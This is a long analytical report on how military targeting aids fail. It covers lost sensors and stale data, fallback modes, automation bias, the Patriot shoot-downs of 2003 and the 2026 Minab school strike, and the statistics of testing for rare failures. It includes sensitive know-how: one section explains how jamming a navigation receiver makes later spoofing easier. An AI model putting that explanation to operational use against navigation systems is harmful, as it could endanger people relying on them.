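Most experiments on missing sensors come from self-driving research. *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that many earlier models used points measured by lidar to decide which parts of the camera picture to use. If the lidar failed, such a model could detect nothing even with working cameras. The *BEVFusion* design processed each sensor's data separately before combining the results, and scored 15.7 to 28.9 percentage points higher than existing methods under simulated lidar faults. *MetaBEV* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the complete loss of one kind of sensor. Its model still scored 69.2 on a 100-point detection measure without cameras, and it beat an earlier fusion model by 35.5 points without lidar.

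Whether a second sensor works as a backup depends on how the developers built and trained the model. Testers can check by switching off each sensor in turn. The same is probably true of targeting aids, but the figures from cars do not carry over, because a car detects objects tens of metres away rather than thousands. The car experiments mostly cover missing or damaged input, so a feed that repeats an old picture needs a separate test.

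### Showing how old the data is

Every item on a targeting screen has at least two times attached to it, one for when the object was observed and one for when the record reached the system. A label reading "updated 10:04" may give only the second. If the targeting aid received a copy of a database at 10:04, a building that an analyst last checked in 2019 will look as if it has just been checked.

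A better display shows the time of observation beside each item and, for anything that can move, draws the growing circle from the tracking example. The system should also check video for runs of identical frames, which suggest that the feed has stopped. A live camera's electronic noise makes successive frames differ slightly even when nothing in the scene moves. The sender can also add a counter to every message, and the receiver can raise an alarm when the counter stalls. Checks based on time need accurate clocks, but many systems set their clocks from satellite navigation, which the enemy may be jamming.

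A record's age doesn't show whether a correction has failed to reach the system, because a year-old record of a bridge is usually still right and a day-old record may already have been corrected in another database. The system would have to know which database holds the authoritative version and check it before anyone acts. The best-known failure of this kind predates the current software. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told a congressional committee that July that planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong. Checks against several databases failed to catch the mistake because none of them listed the embassy at its current address, although it had been there since 1996 and US officials had visited it. Outdated records have come up again in the case of the school at Minab.

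### Two units with different pictures

Suppose two units share a map and lose contact at 10:00. The first unit watches a truck drive north and moves its symbol on the map. The second doesn't learn of this, but it discovers that a building on the map is a clinic and marks it as protected. At 10:30 each unit's map is more accurate than the other's in some parts and less accurate in others, and neither unit can tell which parts.

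Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved a conjecture by the computer scientist Eric Brewer that no software system can keep its copies of shared data identical and also answer every request while its parts are out of contact. It must either refuse some requests until contact returns or let the copies diverge. An army at war will mostly choose to keep answering. A Patriot missile battery cut off from its wider network in 2003 was in the same position, with only its own picture of the sky to go by.

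Reconnection can also cause errors. The merging software may keep both positions of the truck and show two launchers. If it keeps only the newest entry, it may replace the clinic marking with older information that someone retyped at 10:29. It may also count one informant's report as two independent reports if both units passed it on.

### Why jamming can make later spoofing easier

A navigation receiver that is tracking the real satellite signals looks for the next signal in a narrow window around the expected time and frequency. A spoofer has to match the real signals closely and then gradually draw the receiver away from them. If a jammer first makes the receiver lose the real signals, the receiver starts a wide search, and when the jamming stops it may lock on to the strongest signal it finds, which can be the false one. Encrypted military signals make spoofing much harder, and a receiver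 that checks a new position against its inertial sensors may still detect that the position is false.

Jamming weakens that check too, because the range of believable positions widens with every minute without satellite navigation. Similarly, in the tracking example, the software can reject a false report that puts the truck 3 kilometres away one second after a sighting, because the truck could not have moved that far. After four minutes it could have, so the same report is believable. An enemy who jams first therefore needs less precision to deceive the system. Operators also have fewer working feeds to check against, and they may dismiss signs of an attack because they expect odd readings after an outage.

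### Choosing a fallback mode

A fallback mode is what a system does when it loses its normal inputs or functions. The simplest fallback is to stop. A targeting aid that stops proposes no more targets, so staff must work by hand just when information is scarce, and launchers the aid would have found go unreported.

In a US Navy trial in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Anduril's reply, as Chomsky reports it, gives no date but seems to concern the same event. The company said that a software fault had forced the crews to tow several boats ashore, and that engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed. It also said that events which bring together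 many companies' systems are the right place for such faults to surface. It complained of missing context and factual errors in the press coverage, but did not deny that the boats had failed.

Neither account explains why the boats did not follow their instructions, so the trial is weak evidence about lost feeds. It is better evidence about the fallback, which is to idle. Idling is sensible when a boat's software stops responding properly, and the company is right that trials exist to expose faults, but a stopped boat is also an obstacle. Reuters reported that in another Navy test that July, a boat stalled and a second one smashed into it and vaulted over its deck. In combat, idle boats would be easy targets, and an enemy who learned what makes them stop would try to trigger it.

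A system that loses data stays useful if it keeps running and shows a warning. Báo Mới's *Máy bay không người lái Ukraine 'rụng như sung'* (2026) reports that Ukrainian pilots lost their video completely during one attack on Russian air defences in Crimea and relied on automatic flight. It also describes how dozens of other drones crashed when their video broke up, at a cost of more than a million dollars. But people stop reading a warning that is always there. A banner saying "some data may be out of date" would be true on nearly every day of a war, whereas a commander can act on a warning that one truck's position is four minutes old.

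Narrowing the task means dropping the functions that depend on the lost feed. A targeting aid without live video could keep listing bridges and bunkers but stop proposing moving targets. This requires developers to work out beforehand which functions need which feeds. Ukrainian drone pilots narrowed their task differently, by flying more slowly to keep their Starshield links. Mint reports that slower drones were easier to shoot down, that units often needed more of them to hit one target, and that some missions, including intercepting missiles, became impossible.

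Handing over to a person works only if that person has the controls, the time and the information. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes a June 2025 test in which a drone boat switched itself into autonomous mode while a crewed boat was towing it. Someone on the dock had accidentally released its safety lock remotely. The towboat's captain couldn't take control, and the drone capsized his boat and threw him into the water. Another crew rescued him, and it was all over in three minutes. Engineers afterwards added a physical button and a prominent display of the boat's current mode. A targeting screen needs the same kind of display, because an analyst who doesn't know that the aid has switched to a fallback will trust it as much as before. The number of decisions handed over also matters.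 If one outage gives an analyst 24 decisions that take two minutes each, the last will wait 46 minutes for attention.

A backup link can make these choices less frequent. Ukraine's defence ministry began setting up other channels after the October cap. Many of the country's short-range drones already use radio or trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. The options for longer flights are poor. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Báo Mới, said radio and mobile-phone networks were expensive, slow to respond and hard to scale up.

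### A smaller model on the unit's own computer

The last option is to run a smaller model locally, so that a unit cut off from the data centre still has a model to use. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe one they built for the company EdgeRunner AI in *EdgeRunner 20B*. They started with a language model of about 20 billion parameters that OpenAI had released for anyone to use, and trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They then compared it with GPT-5, then one of the strongest cloud models, on four sets of questions about infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge.

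Each model answered at three levels of reasoning effort, which gives twelve comparisons. The local model did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference. That is impressive for a model small enough to run without a data centre, but it doesn't show that the models are equal in those seven comparisons. On the medical questions at medium effort, the local model made 32 percent more errors than GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant because the set had only 446 questions. At high effort, GPT-5 was clearly better on the same questions. The company wrote the tests, used another language model to grade the answers and keeps the tests secret, although it offers to let US military staff audit them.

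None of the questions required the model to identify a target. Their answers were in official doctrine, which changes slowly, so a copy of it on a laptop stays useful for months. An officer who asks which launchers could reach the base tonight needs current tracks, but the local model has only those that arrived before the link failed. The model can replace the lost computing power but not the lost data, and it may describe positions that are four minutes old as fluently as live ones.

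## How errors pass human review: the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 and the Minab strike of 2026

A stale position or a wrong label does harm only when someone acts on it, and in American practice a person has to approve the strike. That person can check how old the position is and where the label came from. For about thirty years, psychologists have studied how often people check a machine's output in this way.

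### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people respond when a computer aid misses a problem or gives a wrong instruction. Student volunteers in a simple flight simulator had to watch a set of gauges while doing other tasks. Some had an aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid missed a real problem, students using it responded 59 percent of the time, while students without an aid responded to 97 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about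 65 percent of the time, even though their gauges showed it was wrong. Students in a simulator have little at stake, but an earlier experiment by the same group found similar errors among professional airline pilots.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a task closer to targeting, in which 18 participants matched friendly units with enemy targets. The software either organised the relevant information or recommended a match, and it was right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other. Reliable help made people faster. In the 80 percent condition, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. In the 60 percent condition, both kinds of mistake reduced it. A plausible explanation is that people stop checking recommendations from software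 that is usually right, but still have to make the comparison themselves when it only displays facts. The sample was small, but the result matters for targeting aids that suggest a target and a weapon together.

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. Suppose the same rates hold for an analyst who checks 1,000 labels. The analyst would miss 35 errors if 500 labels were wrong, and 3 if the developers improved the model until only 10 were wrong. The better model is still much safer, but the analyst catches 70 percent of its errors instead of 93 percent, so safety improves less than the model's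 score suggests.

People also reject sound advice. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the computer aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust, even when the aid didn't deserve it. Explaining a targeting aid's weaknesses could therefore reassure analysts without helping them spot its errors.

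Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger test with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-trust it, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, not officers on duty, but the result still gives an army reason to check whether a short introductory course on AI improves its analysts' reviews or only makes them trust the system more.

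### A British Tornado and an American Hornet

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot is an air-defence system that uses radar and computers to track and classify flying objects and guide missiles against them. The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, in 2004.

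According to the inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The software classified objects by how they flew, and the descending Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

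The battery then sent an identification query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no answer. The inquiry thought the Tornado's equipment had most likely lost power without any warning to the crew. The lack of an answer was weak evidence of a missile, because a friendly jet with a failed transponder would not answer either.

The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery and could see little of the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not false alarms. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified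 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, the battery was in automatic firing mode with its launchers on standby. A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired. If this account is right, the commander meant only to prepare the launchers, but the order had the effect of approving the launch.

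The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot's performance in January 2005. It found that the identification equipment had performed poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little of what they saw. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the way crews were taught to trust the software. That approach might suit a massed missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and about 60 Patriot units were watching the sky. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With three million such observations, an error rate of one in a million would still produce three false classifications, any of which could kill a crew. The false alarms in the earlier launcher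 example also arose because non-targets far outnumbered targets.

Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules by hand, so an inquiry could read the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad. An investigator could not do the same with a model that had learned its classifications from examples. Most of the other problems would arise with either kind of software. A crew that sees a symbol without the evidence behind it, has lost its other sources and must decide within a minute would be in just as bad a position if a learned model had produced the symbol.

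### How a school at Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. In October, its officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. However, a Pentagon official said the inquiry was still under way. The findings were still unpublished on 27 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

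The public account of the decisions therefore rests mainly on unnamed officials, and much of the coverage retells two sets of interviews. One set is CNN's, and the other appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The Straits Times credits the same main findings to Bloomberg News. Satellite pictures independently support some details about the site.

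The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on the preliminary investigation, reports that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Los Angeles Times reports that the site was still classified as a Guard facility when it was entered into the Maven Smart System.

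The missiles seem to have gone where planners sent them. A Reuters analysis, carried in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school and at least six buildings in the neighbouring compound were the only places struck within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March. The error was in the target record rather than the weapons, as it was in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

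Straight Arrow News reports that satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, and that pictures from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the school had been walled off since 2015, while the Los Angeles Times says the work appears to have been complete by 2017. By all three accounts, the school had been separated from the base for about nine years or more at the time of the 2026 strike.

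The Los Angeles Times also describes a 2018 picture showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Pictures from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, showed dozens of people who appeared to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's Romanian retelling of CNN's investigation. The school also had its own website.

At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Planners who worked from the database could see the note only if they also searched the other tool. The correction, also described among the failures of data feeds, went undelivered for more than six years.

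Before the war, analysts hurried to update records on thousands of possible targets but did not finish. They started with mobile targets and the sites they thought most dangerous to American forces, and left fixed sites until later, according to Aydogan (2026), who also summarises CNN's report. Updating mobile targets first makes sense for locations, because a missile truck can leave in minutes, but it did not correct the records of buildings whose use had changed. The record for Minab probably had this kind of error, with the right coordinates but the wrong description.

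Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that the Pentagon's systems warned of outdated records. According to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, the warnings were in two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database and its intended successor, MARS. Antena 3 adds that a senior officer had to sign off on such a record before the site could join the target list. Senior commanders approved anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

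American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its sources say that the order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise the targets. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before this attack, Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. These teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists, which include schools (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their staff by about 90 percent, and the team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times attributed the missing review partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. The newspaper adds that such a review was routine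 but not compulsory, and that it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to the same officials. It isn't clear why they expected this. If the account is accurate, they made an error of omission much like those of the students in the simulator, who assumed nothing was wrong when their aid gave no alert.

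Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that it is not the company's job to ensure the quality of Maven's data or to detect flawed intelligence, and that no evidence shows a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. The denial and the officials' account can both be true, since software can meet its specification while its users rely on a function it never had.

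A learned model's role is less certain. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that the language model Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't establish that Claude suggested the school. The Los Angeles Times says only that the site "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, which leaves open whether the software or its users put it on the list. There is much stronger public evidence of a bad record than of a bad prediction by a model.

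### The number of dead

Published death tolls differ by as much as 26. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, a total of 182 people, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) notes that Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175 people had died. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

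Later counts agree on 156 deaths. ABC Color lists 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives 168 as the total killed, including adults, but reports that the Minab prosecutor later counted 156, among them 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The lower total is probably more reliable because it is broken down by group and because an Iranian prosecutor had no obvious reason to understate it. Amnesty International and the American outlet Drop Site News also give 156, though these counts may share a source.

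### Missing warnings and overridden warnings

Some accounts blame the Minab strike on warnings that never reached the decision-makers, and others on warnings that commanders overrode. An army can fix the first problem by connecting two databases, but that won't help if officers dismiss the warnings they already get.

The accounts mostly describe different warnings. The analyst's note was about this one site and stayed in the unconnected tool. The messages that commanders overrode were about the age of records in general, and nothing suggests that they mentioned a school. A commander could therefore have waived a notice that a record was ten years old without learning what had changed. The warning that staff hoped to see in Maven was of another kind, and the Los Angeles Times does not explain whether the age notices from the two databases also appeared there.

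Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives another account, from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They blamed the people who analyse satellite pictures and compile target lists, saying these analysts failed to recognise subtle changes in the imagery and either missed public information about the school or did not add it to the database. The later reports about the 2019 note support the second possibility, since someone had seen the change. A painted playground also does not seem like a subtle change, and an Associated Press analysis in KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* found features visible from the air that could have identified the school as civilian before the strike.

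The database's warnings about the records were right and people overrode them, which is not automation bias but an error closer to the one the students made with the Fort Sill photographs. One reason may be that most of the warnings pointed to no serious mistake. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 target records carry a notice that they are out of date, and that 3 of those 600 sites have become civilian. A commander who waives every notice is right 597 times, so each notice looks like bureaucracy, but the other three strikes are still catastrophic. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a record with a recent satellite picture, ten people could check all 600 in ten hours. Proper vetting takes longer, but even a quick look might have raised a question about a school with a soccer pitch.

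### Would a test of the software have found these failures?

The table shows what testers could have learned from the software alone, and what they could have learned only by including its users, its data and the organisation around it in their tests.

| Failure | Would a test of the software alone have found it? |
|---|---|
| Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile also fitted a descending jet | Yes, if the test included the flight paths of friendly aircraft returning to base |
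| The Tornado did not answer the identification query | Partly. Testers could not have predicted the fault, but they could have withheld the answer and watched what Patriot did next |
| The battery's communications equipment had not arrived | No |
| The crew had one minute and little practice with false alarms | No |
| The target record still described the school as a military site | No. The software would have read the record correctly |
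| The 2019 note sat in an unconnected tool | No. Someone would have had to enter a correction in one system and check whether it reached the other |
| Commanders overrode warnings about old records | No. The warnings apparently worked |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | No, if the specification did not require it. Interviews with users might have revealed the expectation |

Only Patriot's classification rule is clearly a software fault that a software test could have caught, and the tester would have had to think of a friendly jet that flies like a missile and does not answer when queried. At Minab, even an image recogniser with perfect precision and recall would have made no difference unless someone had run it on a recent picture of the site and compared the result with the database. Catching several of the other failures would require testing the operators and the system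 together, including the records they use.

### Is a human decision a sufficient safeguard?

The Pentagon responds to worries about AI in targeting by saying that people make the lethal decisions, as Hegseth told the Senate. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials say that the inquiry into the Minab strike continues and that the United States does not target civilians.

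The case for this position is reasonable. A commander can weigh things that no database holds, and can be held to account afterwards in a way that software can't. People also catch errors, as officials did before US forces could board the Chinese ship. Nobody counts these catches systematically, so public evidence overrepresents cases in which review failed.

But in both the Patriot and Minab cases, people were in a position to stop the attack, so a human decision is not sufficient by itself to prevent such errors. This is true even if Semafor's sources are right that people, not AI, caused the strike on the school, since human analysts would have made the mistake and human commanders would have approved it.

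Adding more reviewers helps only if they have different information. If $n$ proposed targets are wrong and each of $k$ independent reviewers catches a share $c$ of the errors that reach them, the expected number that gets through is

$$n\,(1-c)^k$$

With 10 wrong targets and five reviewers who each catch half, this gives about 0.3. But if all five read the same outdated record and nothing on their screens contradicts it, $c$ is close to zero for each of them and all 10 targets get through. The process that the Los Angeles Times describes traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, but a lawyer who receives a site already described as a naval facility will mostly judge whether attacking a naval facility is legal.

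Critics of the strike focus on what the reviewers failed to do. Human Rights Watch points out that the customary laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed in this duty in a way that "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to go ahead with such old intelligence "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School, quoted by Michigan Public, said that civilian protection had lost priority at every level.

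How much time a commander can give reviewers depends on the target. The case for acting quickly is strong for mobile missile launchers, which might kill people if left alone for a day, and for the Patriot crew, who believed that a missile was a minute away. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The case for speed is much weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for years. Planners could have checked it before the war or moved it to a later day's list, and the published accounts do not explain why it had to be hit on the first day.

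The pace of targeting also limits how carefully even diligent reviewers can check each target. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, the one civilian-harm adviser left at Central Command, working a 12-hour day, would have had about two minutes for each. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the command later refilled a handful of the lost positions. Five advisers working the same hours would have had between ten and eleven minutes per target. In that time a person can read a summary and perhaps look at one picture, but can hardly search several databases for a note that contradicts them. If software proposes targets faster and the number of reviewers stays the same, a human still approves each target but has less time to judge it.

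Software might take over some of the checking. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that, after the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these had already caught some anomalies. Such a check doesn't tire after hundreds of records, and it could have found the 2019 note if the two systems had been connected. But no one has published how many bad records it misses or how many false warnings it raises. Some staff already relied on Maven to catch stale intelligence when they had no clear reason to. The new functions give them a reason, so the people who approve strikes may pay even less attention to a bad record that the check misses.

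## Why tests miss rare failures and how to search for them

A test that includes the operators and their records would catch more failures than a test of the software alone, but it could still miss one that occurs once in a thousand decisions. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign, so one wrong decision in a thousand would mean 13 wrong targets. Finding such rare failures takes either a very large number of trials or a method that deliberately searches for them.

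### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose that a model mislabels a share $p$ of all pictures, and that testers show it $n$ pictures picked independently of one another. The chance that the model gets every one right is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate:

$$p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula for small medical trials, where doctors may see no side effects only because they have treated so few patients.

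| Trials, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |
| 29,956 | just under 0.01% |

Showing that a model's failure rate is below a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials if the model makes no mistakes and 473 if it makes one.

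The limit means that a model with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. It is easy to misread this as a 95 percent chance that the model's failure rate is below 1 percent, but that chance also depends on what the testers knew about the model beforehand.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strongly a clean test result supports a lower failure rate. After 520 trials without a failure, the odds that the rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent rise by a factor of only 1.3. A single failure in those 520 trials would instead lower the second odds by a factor of about 1.5. One failure can therefore outweigh a long clean record when failures are rare, although the clean record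 is the stronger evidence when they are common. The paper is a preprint by one researcher at a security company, but its arithmetic is easy to check.

A trial also has to be able to produce the failure it is looking for. In the earlier risk example, one scene in 1,000 showed a school bus. To show that the model mislabels fewer than 1 percent of school buses, testers need 299 pictures of them, which would take about 299,000 random scenes to collect. Photographing buses directly takes much less work, but testers will do that only if they have already thought of buses.

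### What breaks the calculation

Pictures from the same video are rarely independent. If a branch hides half of a launcher in one frame, it probably hides half of it in the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model of this problem in which the chance of $n$ clean trials is

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

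where $\lambda$ is the chance that another failure follows a failure. With independent trials, a recogniser that fails 1 percent of the time gets through 299 trials about 5 percent of the time. If $\lambda$ is 90 percent, it gets through 73 percent of the time. If $\lambda$ is 100 percent, every trial has the same outcome as the first, and the recogniser gets through any number of trials 99 percent of the time.

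Salako and Zhao also considered a cautious assessor who thinks trial results may depend on one another and assumes the worst case consistent with that doubt. As clean trials accumulate, this assessor's confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean record can also be a sign that the tests were too easy or that the checking procedure missed failures. But the effect is not always this severe. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assuming independence sometimes makes little or no difference and sometimes makes too much difference to ignore.

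Survey statisticians use a simpler correction. If $n$ pictures come in clips of $m$ frames, and results within a clip have a correlation of $\rho$, the pictures are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 300 frames from ten clips of 30 frames each. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 19 independent pictures, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to 14 percent. If all the frames in a clip succeed or fail together, each clip counts as a single observation, a point that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes about groups of related questions in language-model tests. The limit is then 26 percent. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because every result in it is the same. Unless they have results from an earlier model that sometimes failed, the safe choice is to count each clip as one trial.

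The calculation also applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose that all 299 pictures show clear weather, but a fifth of the scenes in the field are hazy. The test puts no limit at all on the error rate in haze, so the overall limit is

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 20.8\%$$

The true failure rate is probably much lower, but the test doesn't prove it. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) lists small samples, too few scenarios and simplified inputs among the weaknesses of Pentagon AI testing.

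Small differences in how people collect pictures can also lower a model's accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for a standard collection of photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. The drop seemed to come from slightly harder pictures rather than, as the researchers had suspected, from developers tuning their models to the old test set over the years.

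Tuning is a bigger danger when the test set is small. Suppose that developers try 20 versions of a model on the same 299 pictures, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent. If the versions fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one makes no mistakes is about 64 percent. If the developers then report only that version, its perfect score is almost no evidence that it is reliable.

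Wrong labels can make a model look worse or better than it is. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. A perfect model would seem to fail wherever the label was wrong, so testers usually recheck pictures where the model and the label disagree. But they have no reason to recheck a picture when both are wrong in the same way, which could easily happen if the same annotators labelled the training and test pictures. If testers can detect only half of the model's mistakes from the labels, 299 trials with no detected failures put the upper limit on its failure rate at 2 percent instead of 1.

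Any change to the software after the test weakens the result. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert mention that the US Navy updated the Aegis combat system on a ship at sea in 2024. They recommend regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests on each new version to check that a repair has not broken something else. Regression testing works well with saved pictures, unless the developers have used those pictures to train the new version. Live tests are much harder to repeat. If each trial takes ten minutes of flying, 2,995 trials take about 500 hours.

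Finally, the formula doesn't account for an enemy who chooses situations deliberately. If a model fails on one picture in 10,000 because it misreads launchers parked under a particular kind of awning, an enemy who discovers this can park launchers under those awnings and make the failure common.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Corner cases, which combine several ordinary conditions, are hard to test because their number grows very quickly. Suppose that the launcher model's testers choose eight conditions: light, visibility, camera angle, distance, type of ground, camouflage, vehicle movement and video quality. If each has three levels, such as day, dusk and night, there are

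$$3^8 = 6{,}561$$

different cases. Running 299 trials in each would take almost two million trials.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of cases by covering every combination of two or three conditions instead of every combination of all eight. Testers pick their cases from a covering array, a table in which each row is one test and every pair (or triple) of levels appears in at least one row. In the example below, three conditions produce 27 possible cases, but nine tests are enough to include every pair.

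| Test | Light | Air | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Shallow |
| 2 | Day | Haze | Medium |
| 3 | Day | Dust | Steep |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Medium |
| 5 | Dusk | Haze | Steep |
| 6 | Dusk | Dust | Shallow |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Steep |
| 8 | Night | Haze | Shallow |
| 9 | Night | Dust | Medium |

Test 5 can reveal a failure that happens whenever it is dusk and the air is hazy. If the failure also requires a shallow angle, none of the nine tests can reveal it, because the table doesn't include all three conditions together.

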